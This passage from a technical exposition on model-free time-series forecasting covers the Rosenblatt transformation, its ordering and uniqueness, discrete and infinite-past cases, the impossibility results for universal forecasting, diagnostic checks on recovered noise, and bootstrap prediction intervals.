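Each line uses only values that earlier lines have already rebuilt. A distribution function with a flat stretch has no unique inverse there, but the data land on a flat stretch with probability zero. Continuing one step past the data gives the predictive equation

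$$Y_{n+1} = F_{n+1}^{-1}\big(\Phi(Z_{n+1}) \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n\big).$$

Knowing that the transformation exists is of limited help in forecasting, because writing it down one step past the data requires $F_{n+1}(\cdot \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$, which is the predictive distribution itself. The transformation does give the forecaster a way to organize the estimation, because an estimated transformation yields noise values to check and resample.

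### Two values in two orders

Take a Gaussian autoregression with variance 1 and lag correlation 0.5, and suppose the series starts with the values 1 and 0. The first uniform is $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. Given $Y_1 = 1$, the second value is normal with mean 0.5 and variance $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so

$$U_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.75}}\right) = \Phi(-0.577) = 0.282.$$

The normal noise values are therefore 1 and −0.577. The inverse transformation returns $Y_1 = 1$ and $Y_2 = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.866 \times (-0.577) = 0$.

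The proof works equally well if we start from the second value and then condition the first on it. The noise comes out quite different:

| Order | Value transformed first | Value transformed second |
|---|---|---|
| Forward in time | $Y_1 = 1$: uniform 0.841, normal 1.00 | $Y_2 = 0$ given $Y_1$: uniform 0.282, normal −0.58 |
| Backward in time | $Y_2 = 0$: uniform 0.500, normal 0.00 | $Y_1 = 1$ given $Y_2$: uniform 0.876, normal 1.15 |

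Rosenblatt pointed out that $k$ variables have $k!$ versions of the transformation, one for each ordering. Pournaderi shows that in the Gaussian case, the squares of the normal noise values have the same sum in every order. Here the sum is 1.33 in both orders. Reordering can still greatly change how the sum is divided among the noise values. For two variables with correlation 0.9 and values 2 and 0, Pournaderi gets noise values of 2.00 and −4.13 in one order and 0.00 and 4.59 in the other.

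A forecaster has to work forward in time, but more than one transformation does this. For instance, replacing every $U_t$ by $1-U_t$ gives another i.i.d. uniform series. Covington and Miller (2026), in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, prove that the transformation is unique, apart from events of probability zero, once we fix the order and require each noise value to increase with the current observation. Versions that do not increase are no worse for forecasting if the conditional distributions are known, because putting a fresh uniform draw through the matching inverse gives the same predictive distribution in every version that works forward in time.

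Covington and Miller also prove a converse. If a forecaster computes the $U_t$ from an assumed set of conditional distributions, the outputs are i.i.d. uniform only if the assumed joint distribution is the true one. If it is wrong, the joint distribution of some finite stretch of the outputs differs from that of i.i.d. uniform variables. This supports Politis's preference for judging a method by its noise, but the guarantee requires the forecaster to fix the transformation before looking at the data. In Covington and Miller's example, $X$ is a single uniform observation, so both $X$ and $1-X$ are valid outputs. An analyst who looks at the data and reports the smaller one gets a value below 0.05 with probability 0.10 rather than 0.05. Someone who adjusts a transformation until the noise looks right and then tests it on the same series has a similar problem.

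### Adding outside predictors

Wu and colleagues extend the existence result to forecasts that use outside variables, such as an index of geopolitical risk when forecasting stock market volatility. They assume that $Y_1,\dots,Y_T$ and the outside variables $X_1,\dots,X_m$ together have a joint density for every $T$ and $m$. Then there is a function $g$ such that $Z = g(Y,X)$ consists of $T+m$ independent standard normal values, and a function $h$ such that $h(Z)$ has the same joint distribution as $(Y,X)$.

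The proof applies Rosenblatt's construction to a longer list of values. It begins with $U_1 = F(Y_1)$ and $U_2 = F(Y_2 \mid Y_1)$ and continues in the same way until there are $T+m$ uniforms. Wu and colleagues compare this with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the uniforms gives $g$, and applying the conditional quantile functions in the same order gives $h$.

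The theorem guarantees only that the rebuilt data have the right distribution, but the predictive equation used for forecasting must continue the observed series itself. The proof shows that this is possible when densities exist, because the quantile functions then return the actual data with probability 1.

The order of the list matters too. If all the $Y$ values come before the $X$ values, each $Y_t$ is conditioned only on earlier $Y$ values, and the outside variables cannot improve the forecast. Suppose the variance of today's return depends on yesterday's risk index. The forecaster then needs the order $X_0, Y_1, X_1, Y_2, \dots$, so that $Y_t$ is also conditioned on $X_{t-1}$. The theorem covers this order as well, because variables that have a joint density in one order have one in every order.

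The density assumption rules out discrete variables and redundant ones, such as an index together with its square. Once the index is known, its square has only one possible value, so the transformation always returns 1 instead of a uniformly distributed value.

The theorem does not provide a way to find $g$ and $h$. Both depend on unknown conditional distributions, so Wu and colleagues call them "oracle functions". The theorem also does not imply that the true $g$ has the GARCHX form they use in practice, or that one observed series is enough to estimate it. They describe their result as more general than that of Wang and Politis, who impose strict conditions on the series. It is more general as a result about existence, but Wang and Politis needed the extra conditions to prove consistency.

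### Discrete data

Suppose the probability of a dry day is 0.8 after a dry day and 0.4 after a wet day, with dry coded as 0 and wet as 1. After a dry day, the transformation gives $U_t = 0.8$ if the weather stays dry and $U_t = 1$ if it rains. After a wet day, it gives 0.4 or 1. These outputs are neither uniform nor independent of the past.

No one-to-one recoding of today's weather can produce i.i.d. noise. The recoded variable takes two values, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 after a dry day but 0.4 and 0.6 after a wet one, while i.i.d. noise must have the same probabilities after both. Rosenblatt (1959) found the general condition in *Stationary Processes as Shifts of Functions of Independent Random Variables*. Suppose the analyst wants to compute noise from the data that is independent of the past and, together with the past, determines the current value. Such noise exists only if the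 jumps in the conditional distribution function have the same sizes after almost every past. Continuous distributions satisfy this condition because they have no jumps, but few discrete series do.

The standard repair adds randomness. Draw a separate uniform value $V_t$ for each observation, and if the observed value is $y$, set

$$U_t = P(Y_t < y \mid \text{past}) + V_t\, P(Y_t = y \mid \text{past}).$$

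After a dry day, this spreads "dry" evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.8 and "wet" evenly over the interval from 0.8 to 1. After a wet day, the intervals run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1. In both cases, each outcome's interval is as long as its probability, so $U_t$ is uniform regardless of the past, and the earlier proof of independence applies.

Covington and Miller trace the single-variable version to Ferguson in 1967, and the sequential version to Rüschendorf in 1981 and Brockwell in 2007. *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (2013) proves that the randomized value is uniform whatever the variable's distribution, so the repair also works for mixed data such as daily rainfall, which is exactly zero on dry days and continuous on wet ones.

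The randomization loses no information. An output of 0.63 means "dry" after a dry day and "wet" after a wet one, and Covington and Miller prove in general that the outputs determine the data with probability 1. However, two analysts with the same data and different draws of $V_t$ will recover different noise. For categories with no natural order, the analyst must also choose an order, and this choice affects the noise. In Covington and Miller's example, four networks are equally likely, and the one that contains only the first of two possible links becomes $(1+V)/4$ under one acceptable order and $(2+V)/4$ under another.

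A forecaster who knows the conditional distribution does not need the repair, because the transformation from noise to data also works for discrete values. After a dry day, for example, the forecaster draws a uniform number and predicts "dry" if it is below 0.8. The repair's extra randomness is needed only to recover noise from past observations.

Faymonville and colleagues avoid the transformation altogether. No set of air-quality levels had exactly 95% coverage in their example, so they reverse the task. The user chooses a set of values, and the method estimates the probability that the next observation will fall in it. For a series that is Markov of order 1, their simplest estimate is a relative frequency:

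$$\hat P(Y_{n+1} \in S \mid Y_n = x) = \frac{\text{number of times a value in } S \text{ followed } x}{\text{number of times any value followed } x}.$$

Suppose today's level is 2, and the record contains 180 earlier days at level 2, 20 of which were followed the next day by level 3 or worse. The estimated probability of level 3 or worse tomorrow is 11%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 7% to 16%. The interval describes uncertainty about that probability, not the range of tomorrow's air quality. Faymonville and colleagues derive large-sample formulas for such intervals but recommend bootstrap versions because the variances are awkward to compute.

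### A series with no beginning

Theory for stationary series often treats the observed data as part of a series that extends back forever. We can then ask for a single pair of maps that works at every time:

$$\varepsilon_t = G(Y_t, Y_{t-1}, \dots), \qquad Y_t = H(\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_{t-1}, \dots), \qquad \varepsilon_t \text{ i.i.d. uniform}.$$

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Non-parametric Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Innovations Representation*, give this definition of the innovations representation, which goes back to work by Norbert Wiener and Gopinath Kallianpur in the 1950s. The AR(1) has such a representation, apart from a final step that makes its noise uniform. Its noise is $\varepsilon_t = Y_t - \varphi Y_{t-1}$, and the noise alone gives back the series,

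$$Y_t = \varepsilon_t + \varphi\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varphi^2\varepsilon_{t-2} + \cdots,$$

because the weights on old noise shrink towards zero.

For continuous data, the map $G$ is usually easy to construct from the distribution function of $Y_t$ given the whole past. The inverse map $H$ is more difficult. For a finite series, it starts by recovering $Y_1$, but a series with an infinite past has no first value from which to start.

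#### Rosenblatt's two-state chain

In his 1959 paper, Rosenblatt showed that $H$ can fail to exist even for a simple series. One example is a Markov chain with values +1 and −1 that repeats its last value with probability $p \neq ½$, say $p = 0.8$, and switches otherwise. Two-valued data cannot produce uniform noise, so Rosenblatt allowed the noise to have any distribution. The natural choice is $V_t = Y_t Y_{t-1}$, which is +1 for a repeat and −1 for a switch. These values are i.i.d., and Rosenblatt proved that they are essentially the only noise that can be computed from the data in this way.

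But the repeats and switches do not determine the series. The history + + − − − + and its mirror image − − + + + − both give repeat, switch, repeat, repeat, switch. Even a complete record going back forever leaves two equally likely histories. Brossard and Leuridan (2007) show in *Chaînes de Markov constructives indexées par Z* that the value of the chain at any one time supplies exactly the missing information.

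The chain's correlation across $k$ steps is $0.6^k$, which is only 0.006 after ten, so long memory is not to blame. For any starting time $N$, the values up to $N$ and the noise after $N$ determine the whole series. The noise alone is not enough in the limit, even though the values before $N$ carry less and less information about the present as $N$ moves back towards minus infinity. Brossard and Leuridan trace the mistaken intuition that it is enough to an argument by Kallianpur and Wiener in 1956. When $N$ is remote, $Y_N$ on its own gives almost no information about today's value, but $Y_N$ together with all the repeats and switches since then determines it exactly.

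#### When the noise does determine the series

Rosenblatt also gave a criterion for chains in which every state has the same set of transition probabilities, all different. Each noise value then acts as a map from the current state to the next. In the following chain the noise values A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Current state | Next state after A | Next state after B | Next state after C |
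|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two A's in a row lead to state 1 from any state. In an infinite past this has certainly happened, and from then on the noise determines every state. In the two-state chain, a repeat leaves both states unchanged and a switch exchanges them, so no run of noise values sends both to the same state. Rosenblatt's criterion is that the noise determines the chain if and only if some finite run sends every state to the same one. According to *Perte d'information dans les transformations du jeu de pile ou face*, Rosenblatt proved only the "if" part, and Laurent later proved the "only if" part for finite chains.

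Extra randomness also solves the problem for the two-state chain. If we apply the randomized transformation with −1 ranked below +1, the value −1 occupies the interval from 0 to 0.2 after a +1, and from 0 to 0.8 after a −1. An output below 0.2 therefore means −1 whatever came before, an output above 0.8 means +1, and an output in between means that the previous state repeats. We can recover the current state from the most recent output outside the middle band, because every output since then means a repeat. This does not contradict Rosenblatt's result, because the $V_t$ add information that is not in the data.

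Rosenblatt proved a related result for every stationary finite-state chain that can reach each state from every other and has no fixed cycle. For any such chain, some function of present and past i.i.d. uniform noise has the same distribution as the chain, even if no noise computed from the chain can reproduce the chain itself. Wang and colleagues base their neural network method on a relaxation of this kind.

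The problem can also arise with continuous data. Rosenblatt constructed a continuous Markov series that is not determined by the noise $U_t = F(Y_t \mid \text{past})$ but is determined by a different choice of noise. Whether an innovations representation works can therefore depend on which forward-in-time transformation is used, even though this choice does not affect forecasts from a finite history.

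Wiener conjectured that a stationary series is a function of present and past i.i.d. noise exactly when its remote past carries no information. Rosenblatt (2009), in *A comment on a conjecture of N. Wiener*, recalls that he had proved this for Markov chains with countably many states, and shows that the conjecture is false in general. His counterexample, which relies on a theorem of Kalikow, places a random mark, + or −, at every integer. A walker steps left or right at random and records each step and the mark where it stands. The remote past of this record carries no information, but no function of present and past i.i.d. noise has the same distribution as the record. In *A Conversation with Murray Rosenblatt* (2009), he called finding necessary and sufficient conditions "still a very interesting question".

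#### Why finite samples escape

A transformation still exists for $n$ observations. A finite series has a first value, and the Rosenblatt transformation gives that value its own noise value. In the two-state chain, $Y_1$ and the repeats and switches that follow determine the whole series, and the randomized version of the transformation makes all $n$ noise values uniform. Rosenblatt cited an earlier result of Paul Lévy that covers sequences with a starting point under broad conditions. The problem arises only in the infinite version, which has no first value to supply the missing sign.

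Forecasting does not require rebuilding the past from noise, because the predictive equation takes the observed data as input. In this example the equation is $Y_{n+1} = Y_n V_{n+1}$, and if the latest value is +1, the next is +1 with probability 0.8. A forecaster who kept only the record of repeats and switches would have to give +1 a probability of 0.5.

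## When the transformation can be estimated from one series

The Rosenblatt transformation of $n$ observations requires $n$ conditional distributions, all unknown to the forecaster. If the series is stationary, a record of 1,000 values contains 1,000 examples of a single value, 999 of a pair and 998 of a triple, but only one stretch of length 1,000. Politis points out in his 2015 book that the last of the $n$ distributions would have to be estimated from a single point in $n$ dimensions. The forecaster cannot learn anything from one point about how the last value would vary if the earlier values stayed the same. The transformation exists, but the forecaster cannot estimate it without further assumptions, and Wang and Politis give this as their reason for assuming more structure.

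### The cost of each extra lag

If the series is Markov of order $p$, then apart from the first few values there is only one unknown conditional distribution, $F(y \mid x)$, where $x$ stands for the last $p$ values. A kernel method estimates it from what followed past occasions when the last $p$ values were within a distance $h$ of the present ones. *Nonparametric sequential prediction of stationary time series* (Györfi, 2009) states that such local averages are consistent for independent observations if $h \to 0$ and $nh^p \to \infty$. The first condition brings the matches closer to the present values, and the second makes the number of matches grow.

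The two conditions pull against each other. If $F$ is smooth in $x$, using matches up to a distance $h$ away causes a bias of order $h^2$. There are about $nh^p$ matches, so the random error is of order $1/\sqrt{nh^p}$. Setting the two equal gives $h = n^{-1/(4+p)}$ and a total error of order

$$n^{-2/(4+p)}.$$

| Lags $p$ | Error with 1,000 observations | Observations needed for an error of 0.063 |
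|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 250 million |

These figures ignore constants that depend on the series, so they show how fast the data requirement grows rather than the actual error of any forecast. At one observation a day, 250 million observations would take almost 700,000 years.

The cause is a shortage of past stretches that match the latest values. Suppose the values are independent standard normal and the latest ones are all close to zero, where data are most plentiful. About 20% of values lie within 0.25 of zero, so a record of 1,000 contains about 200 matches for one lag. The expected number falls to 0.3 for five lags, and for ten lags the forecaster would need about 11 million observations to expect one match. Dependence between neighbouring values makes matches more common, but their number still falls quickly as lags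 are added.

### Forecasting every stationary series

A better method might work under weaker assumptions. In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether a single method could work for every binary series that is stationary and ergodic. In an ergodic series, the long-run frequency of every pattern in a single record equals its probability, so an endless record would reveal the whole distribution. The method would have to learn the distribution fast enough to estimate, at each step, the probability that the next value is 1 given everything observed so far. The error in these estimates would have to tend to zero with probability 1.

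David Bailey proved in his 1976 Stanford thesis that no such rule exists, and Boris Ryabko found a simpler argument in 1988. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a short proof. It uses a hidden Markov chain on the states 0, 1, 2, and so on. The chain always moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. From any later state $s$ it either returns to 0 or moves on to $s+1$, each with probability 1/2. The forecaster sees only the label of each state. States 0 and 1 are labelled 0, and the even states from 2 upwards are labelled 1. We choose the labels of the odd states from 3 upwards after studying the forecaster's rule.

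Suppose the chain starts at 0 and has just reached state $2k$ for the first time. It has never visited state $2k+1$, so the record contains no information about that state's label. The next observation is 1 with probability 1/2 if the label is 1, and with probability 0 if the label is 0. We pick label 1 if the forecaster's estimate is more likely to be below 1/4, and label 0 otherwise. The chain starts at 0 with probability 1/4, and the estimate is on the wrong side of 1/4 in at least half of those cases. The error is therefore at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/8. This holds for every $k$, so with probability at least 1/8 the forecaster makes errors of this size infinitely often.

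We built this series to make one rule fail, so a different rule might forecast it well. The theorem shows only that no single rule works for all the series it covers.

#### Weaker goals that forecasters can reach

The large errors in this example become rare. The chain visits state 10 once in 1,024 steps on average, and state 20 about once in a million. Weaker guarantees are therefore still possible. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) describes three ways to get around Bailey's theorem: accepting a weaker form of convergence, forecasting only at selected times, or restricting the class of series.

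One weaker form is convergence in probability, where the chance of an error above any fixed size tends to zero. Forecasters can achieve this for all stationary binary series by using Donald Ornstein's 1978 solution to a second problem of Cover's. In that problem, the value to forecast stays fixed while the forecaster receives more and more of its past, and Ornstein found a rule whose error tends to zero with probability 1. If the forecaster applies the same rule to a growing record, the error after $n$ observations has the same distribution as in Cover's second problem, because the series is stationary, so it tends to zero in probability.

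Model-free prediction needs the whole conditional distribution, usually for real-valued data. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet, 1997) showed how to estimate it for every stationary real-valued series, with convergence in a similarly weak sense. The method rounds the data, finds the most recent earlier occurrences of the last few rounded values, and uses the histogram of what followed them as the estimate. As the record grows, the forecaster slowly increases the number of lags, the number of matches and the precision of the rounding.

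Another achievable goal is for the error, averaged over all forecasts so far, to tend to zero with probability 1. In *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes*, Morvai and Weiss (2011) proved that one rule for forecasting the conditional mean achieves this for every stationary ergodic series in which $E|Y|^p$ is finite for some $p > 1$. They also showed that a finite mean alone is not enough.

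Some universal methods are practical. Biau, Bleakley and colleagues (2008), in *Nonparametric sequential prediction of time series*, combine many simple predictors, each with its own number of lags and its own definition of a match, and give more weight to those with smaller past errors. The combination's average squared error approaches the lowest achievable value for every stationary ergodic series with a finite fourth moment, and on real data the method generally beat standard linear models. Györfi explains that combining is necessary because no fixed schedule for the number of lags and the fineness of the matching works for every bounded ergodic series. Combining adds little error. For data between −1 and 1, a predictor with an initial weight of 1% can beat the combination by at most $8\ln(100)/n$ in average squared error, or 0.037 after 1,000 forecasts.

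#### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee that holds on average over time does not ensure that today's prediction interval is reliable. Universal guarantees also give no rate of convergence. Morvai and colleagues call it "hopeless" to seek efficient estimates with such a rate unless prior information narrows the class of series. They knew of no application of the rules that solve Cover's second problem to any data, real or simulated. A rule in Morvai and Weiss's 2007 survey shows how slow universal learning can be. It uses the longest recent pattern that has occurred at least $\sqrt n$ times, up to a maximum length of $0.1\log_2 n$ for binary data. The pattern can therefore be no longer than one observation until the record has more than a million observations, and it can reach three only after a billion.

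A forecast requires the conditional distribution only at the latest history, but to recover the noise, a model-free forecaster usually estimates the whole function $F(y \mid x)$ and evaluates it at every past $x$. Nobel (1999), in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes*, proved that no procedure consistently estimates the regression function for every stationary ergodic series of pairs $(X_t, Y_t)$, where $X_t$ may be an outside predictor. The result covers even weak consistency and holds even if all values lie between 0 and 1. For such bounded data, a consistent estimate of the conditional distribution would also give the regression function, so no procedure consistently estimates the conditional distribution for every such series either.

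Universal forecasting is even harder when the series need not be stationary. *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2015) considers every series that some stationary ergodic predictor eventually forecasts accurately, and proves that no single predictor works for all of them.

### Coverage after a particular history

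No useful prediction interval can guarantee 90% coverage given the latest values when the record has a fixed length and nothing is assumed about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with the proof. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) gives the exact statement for independent pairs $(X, Y)$. If a method's coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every $x$ for every distribution of the pairs, then at any $x$ that has probability zero, as every value of a continuous variable does, its interval must have infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

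An example with 90% coverage and 1,000 pairs shows why. For any value $x_0$ and any number $y_0$, we can change the distribution so that $Y$ is always $y_0$ when $X$ falls in a range around $x_0$ so narrow that $X$ lands there once in a million draws. The chance that any of the 1,000 pairs comes from that range is below 0.1%, so the change almost never affects the data. The interval at $x_0$ must contain $y_0$ with probability 90% under the changed distribution, and therefore with probability at least 89.9% under the original one. Since this is true for every $y_0$, the interval has infinite expected length. The theorem is about independent pairs, but the same argument works for a continuous Markov series if we change only what happens after values very close to $x_0$.

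The problem disappears in large samples if the conditional distribution is smooth in $x$, because it then can't change suddenly within a tiny range. Dai and colleagues assume that this distribution has two continuous derivatives in $x$, and they prove that coverage given the latest values approaches the target as the record grows. *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020) bounds the difference between conditional coverage and the target at a given sample size, under assumptions about the errors and how well the forecaster has estimated the prediction function. A Markov series with finitely many values does not have this problem, because the same history recurs, as in the air-quality example.

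### Structure that makes estimation possible

Practical methods assume that the series has a constant or slowly changing distribution, and that the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time. They also assume that the transformation involves few unknown functions, which must usually be smooth.

If the distribution drifts, the forecaster can pool only recent data, and the speed of the drift limits the accuracy. Suppose the mean of a daily series rises by 0.001 a day and the deviations from it are independent with standard deviation 1. An average over the last $b$ days has a random error of $1/\sqrt b$ and lags behind the current mean by about $0.0005\,b$. The typical error is smallest, at 0.11, when $b$ is about 126. Adding older data does not reduce this error unless the forecaster also models the trend.

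Fading dependence makes a long record similar to many separate samples. If it fades slowly, the record is much less informative. In an AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.99$, 1,000 values give an estimate of the mean only about as precise as five independent values would. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz constructed a stationary ergodic series, uniform on 0 to 1, in which the dependence never fades because each value determines the entire past and future. They applied a standard method that divides the range into cells and averages what followed earlier values in the current cell. They chose the cells to make the method fail while still satisfying the usual conditions. With probability at least 1/2, as the forecaster looked further back, the current cell repeatedly contained no earlier values, and the error was at least 0.5 each time.

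One series gives only a single point in $m$ dimensions, but the forecaster can still estimate the transformation if it depends on a small number of unknown functions. For a stationary series that becomes jointly normal after transformation, the forecaster estimates one distribution function and the autocovariances. For a drifting series, these quantities change slowly with time. For a Markov series, the forecaster estimates the conditional distribution of each value given the previous few, and NoVaS has only a few numbers to estimate.

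Having few unknown functions does not help if they are too irregular. Ryabko also proved that no rule can estimate the mean of the next value given only the latest one for every stationary ergodic real-valued series, if the error must tend to zero with probability 1. The counterexample is a first-order Markov series whose values cluster near 0 and near 1. The mean of the next value can be close to 0 after one value and close to 1/2 after another that is almost equal, so knowing what followed similar values in the past does not help estimate it.

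Forecasters cannot rely on the data to confirm these assumptions. Morvai and Weiss proved in *On classifying processes* that no rule can decide from observations whether a stationary ergodic binary series is Markov of some finite order. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet add that essentially no method exists for testing the mixing conditions that describe how fast dependence fades. Forecasters can still assume a structure, recover the noise, and look for signs that the assumption is wrong.

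### Checking the recovered noise

If the target is standard normal noise, the first check is a quantile plot of the sorted noise values against the corresponding normal quantiles. The points should lie close to a straight line. The same should hold for linear combinations of neighbouring values, such as $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$ and $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$, because joint normality requires all of them to be normal. The second check is whether the noise or its squares are autocorrelated. For i.i.d. noise, about 95% of the sample autocorrelations should lie within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt n$, which is $\pm 0.062$ for 1,000 values.

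Like the product series converted to normal values, the next series passes the most common checks although it is strongly dependent. Let $Z_t$ be a Gaussian AR(1) with variance 1 and lag correlation 0.9. Keep its absolute value and choose the sign by tossing a fair coin at each step:

$$\varepsilon_t = S_t\,|Z_t|, \qquad S_t = \pm 1.$$

Each $\varepsilon_t$ is exactly standard normal, and the coin tosses remove all correlation. The next table also uses the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a standardized variable and measures how heavy the tails are.

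| Quantity | Independent normal noise | Random-sign series |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of each value | standard normal | standard normal |
| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis of $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$ | 3 | 5.43 |
| Autocorrelation of squares at lag 1 | 0 | 0.81 |

The usual test of the lag-1 autocorrelation finds a significant correlation in about 23% of long samples from this series. The rate is above 5% because the $\pm 1.96/\sqrt n$ limits are derived for independent data. A longer record does not make detection more likely, because the true correlation is zero. In the other 77% of samples, a forecaster who takes the test result as evidence of independence will give the same 90% interval, $\pm 1.645$, every day. After a value of 2 or −2, that interval contains the next value only 36% of the time.

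Formal tests put a number on what the plots show. The Ljung–Box test combines the first $K$ sample autocorrelations into

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat\rho(k)^2}{n-k}$$

and compares $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. For $K = 10$, a value above 18.3 is evidence of correlation at the 5% level. Applying the same formula to the squares gives the McLeod–Li test, which would easily detect the random-sign series. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of the noise with its target. For uniform noise it measures the largest gap between the empirical and uniform distribution functions, and its 5% limit is about $1.36/\sqrt n$.

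These limits assume that the forecaster did not estimate the transformation from the same data. In an extreme case on the normal route, the forecaster estimates the distribution function by the share of observations at or below each value. If there are no ties, the transformed values are then always $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$ in some order. Their quantile plot is perfect whatever the data, so only the checks on combinations and on dependence are informative. It is fairer to estimate the transformation on the first part of the record and check the noise it produces from the rest. This leaves fewer data for estimation, and the test would also fail if the distribution changed between the two parts, but a forecaster would want to know about such a change anyway.

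## Prediction intervals from resampled noise

Even if the recovered noise passes every check, the forecaster has only an estimate of the transformation. The simplest interval, called the plug-in interval, runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the candidates that the estimated predictive equation produces. It is usually too narrow because it doesn't include the error in estimating the transformation.

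### Two errors, one of them left out

Write $\hat Y_{n+1}$ for the forecast. Its error has two parts:

$$Y_{n+1} - \hat Y_{n+1} = \varepsilon + e.$$

The forecast error is the sum of two parts. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the difference between the next value and the best possible forecast. The second, $e$, is the difference between the best possible forecast and the forecast computed from estimates. Because $\varepsilon$ is independent of the past, the variance of the forecast error is the sum of the two variances. A plug-in interval accounts only for $\varepsilon$.

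In linear regression with normal noise, the half-width of the exact prediction interval is a $t$ quantile times $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+v}$, where the 1 represents the noise and $v$ the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. An interval built from residual quantiles in effect sets $v$ to zero, as Wu and Politis explain in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression* (2024).

A second problem is that the residuals are smaller than the errors on new observations will be, because the forecaster fitted the estimate to the same observations that produced the residuals. For this reason, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) warns that the naive interval can "grossly undercover".

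Suppose a forecaster with a very long record predicts each value by averaging what followed the ten most similar past occasions. The noise is normal with variance 1, and the true mean is the same on all ten occasions. The average has variance 1/10, so the forecast error has variance 1.1. At a past time $t$, however, the ten occasions include $t$ itself, which reduces the variance of the residual to 0.9. A nominal 90% interval based on these residuals covers the next value 86.3% of the time. Using the exact noise distribution instead would raise the coverage only to 88.3%.

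For symmetric noise with density $f$ and an interval that ends at $\pm q$ around the forecast, the coverage lost by ignoring a small $e$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(e)\,|f'(q)|.$$

For a 90% interval and standard normal noise, this loss is $0.17\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$. In an AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$ and 50 observations, the standard error of $\hat\varphi$ is about 0.06. If the latest value is 2, $e$ has variance 0.015 and the loss is only 0.3 percentage points. After an extreme value of 5, the loss is 1.6 points, almost as much as in the ten-occasion example. Estimation error matters more in model-free forecasting, where each forecast relies on a small part of the record.

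### The resampling algorithm

No simple formula for $e$ exists for most transformations. Politis's general algorithm estimates its distribution by making the forecaster's error again on artificial data. For one step ahead it works as follows:

1. Estimate the transformation from the data, recover the noise, and compute the forecast $\hat Y_{n+1}$.
2. Draw $n$ values with replacement from the recovered noise. Put them through the inverse of the estimated transformation to build an artificial series.
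3. Re-estimate the transformation from the artificial series. Use this second estimate and the real past values to compute an artificial forecast $\hat Y^*_{n+1}$.
4. Draw one more noise value. Put it and the real past values into the first estimated predictive equation to get an artificial next value $Y^*_{n+1}$.
5. Record the artificial forecast error $Y^*_{n+1} - \hat Y^*_{n+1}$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 perhaps 1,000 times. If $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the recorded errors, report the interval from $\hat Y_{n+1} + q_{0.05}$ to $\hat Y_{n+1} + q_{0.95}$.

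Step 4 accounts for the noise in the next value, and steps 2 and 3 account for the estimation error. The artificial series is generated from the first estimate of the transformation, which the forecaster knows exactly, so the difference between the two estimates shows how far an estimate from $n$ values tends to be from the true transformation. If the forecaster skipped the re-estimation and used $\hat Y_{n+1}$ in place of $\hat Y^*_{n+1}$, the result would be the plug-in interval again.

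Suppose an AR(1) has an estimated coefficient of 0.9 and a latest value of 2, so the forecast is 1.8. In one round, the artificial series gives a coefficient of 0.84, and the extra noise draw is −0.50. The artificial forecast is $0.84 \times 2 = 1.68$, and the artificial next value is $1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$. The recorded error is $1.3 - 1.68 = -0.38$, with −0.50 from the noise and +0.12 from the estimation.

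Both artificial quantities must start from the real latest value. If the artificial series ended at 0.1 and the forecaster used that value instead, the estimation part would be $0.06 \times 0.1 = 0.006$, which does not measure the error of a forecast made from 2. To ensure this for a series of order $p$, Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, start each artificial series from a random stretch of $p$ consecutive real values, run the fitted equation forward, and re-estimate it. They then replace the last $p$ artificial values with the last $p$ real ones. This method is called the forward bootstrap.

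The algorithm also extends to forecasts several steps ahead. For a nonlinear series, the forecaster has to compute each artificial forecast by simulation too. With 1,000 artificial series and 1,000 simulated futures for each, this takes a million simulations in addition to 1,000 re-estimations.

Re-estimation also requires stronger assumptions than the plug-in interval. The second estimate must be consistent when computed from artificial data, which requires the dependence in those data to fade over time. Wu and Politis assume that the conditional mean pulls large values back towards the centre and that the scale of the noise is bounded. The second assumption excludes Gilda's series with the louder noise, because the scale of that noise has no upper limit. These conditions are sufficient for their proofs, but the algorithm may well work for some series that violate them.

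### Leave-one-out noise

Re-estimation leaves the residuals too small, since the algorithm resamples them as they are. The leave-one-out version corrects them in step 1 by estimating the transformation without $Y_t$ when computing the noise at time $t$. In the ten-occasion example, this means comparing $Y_t$ with the average of the other nine values, so the residual has variance $1 + 1/9 = 1.11$. This is close to the variance of a real forecast error, 1.1, because $Y_t$, like the next value, does not influence its own forecast.

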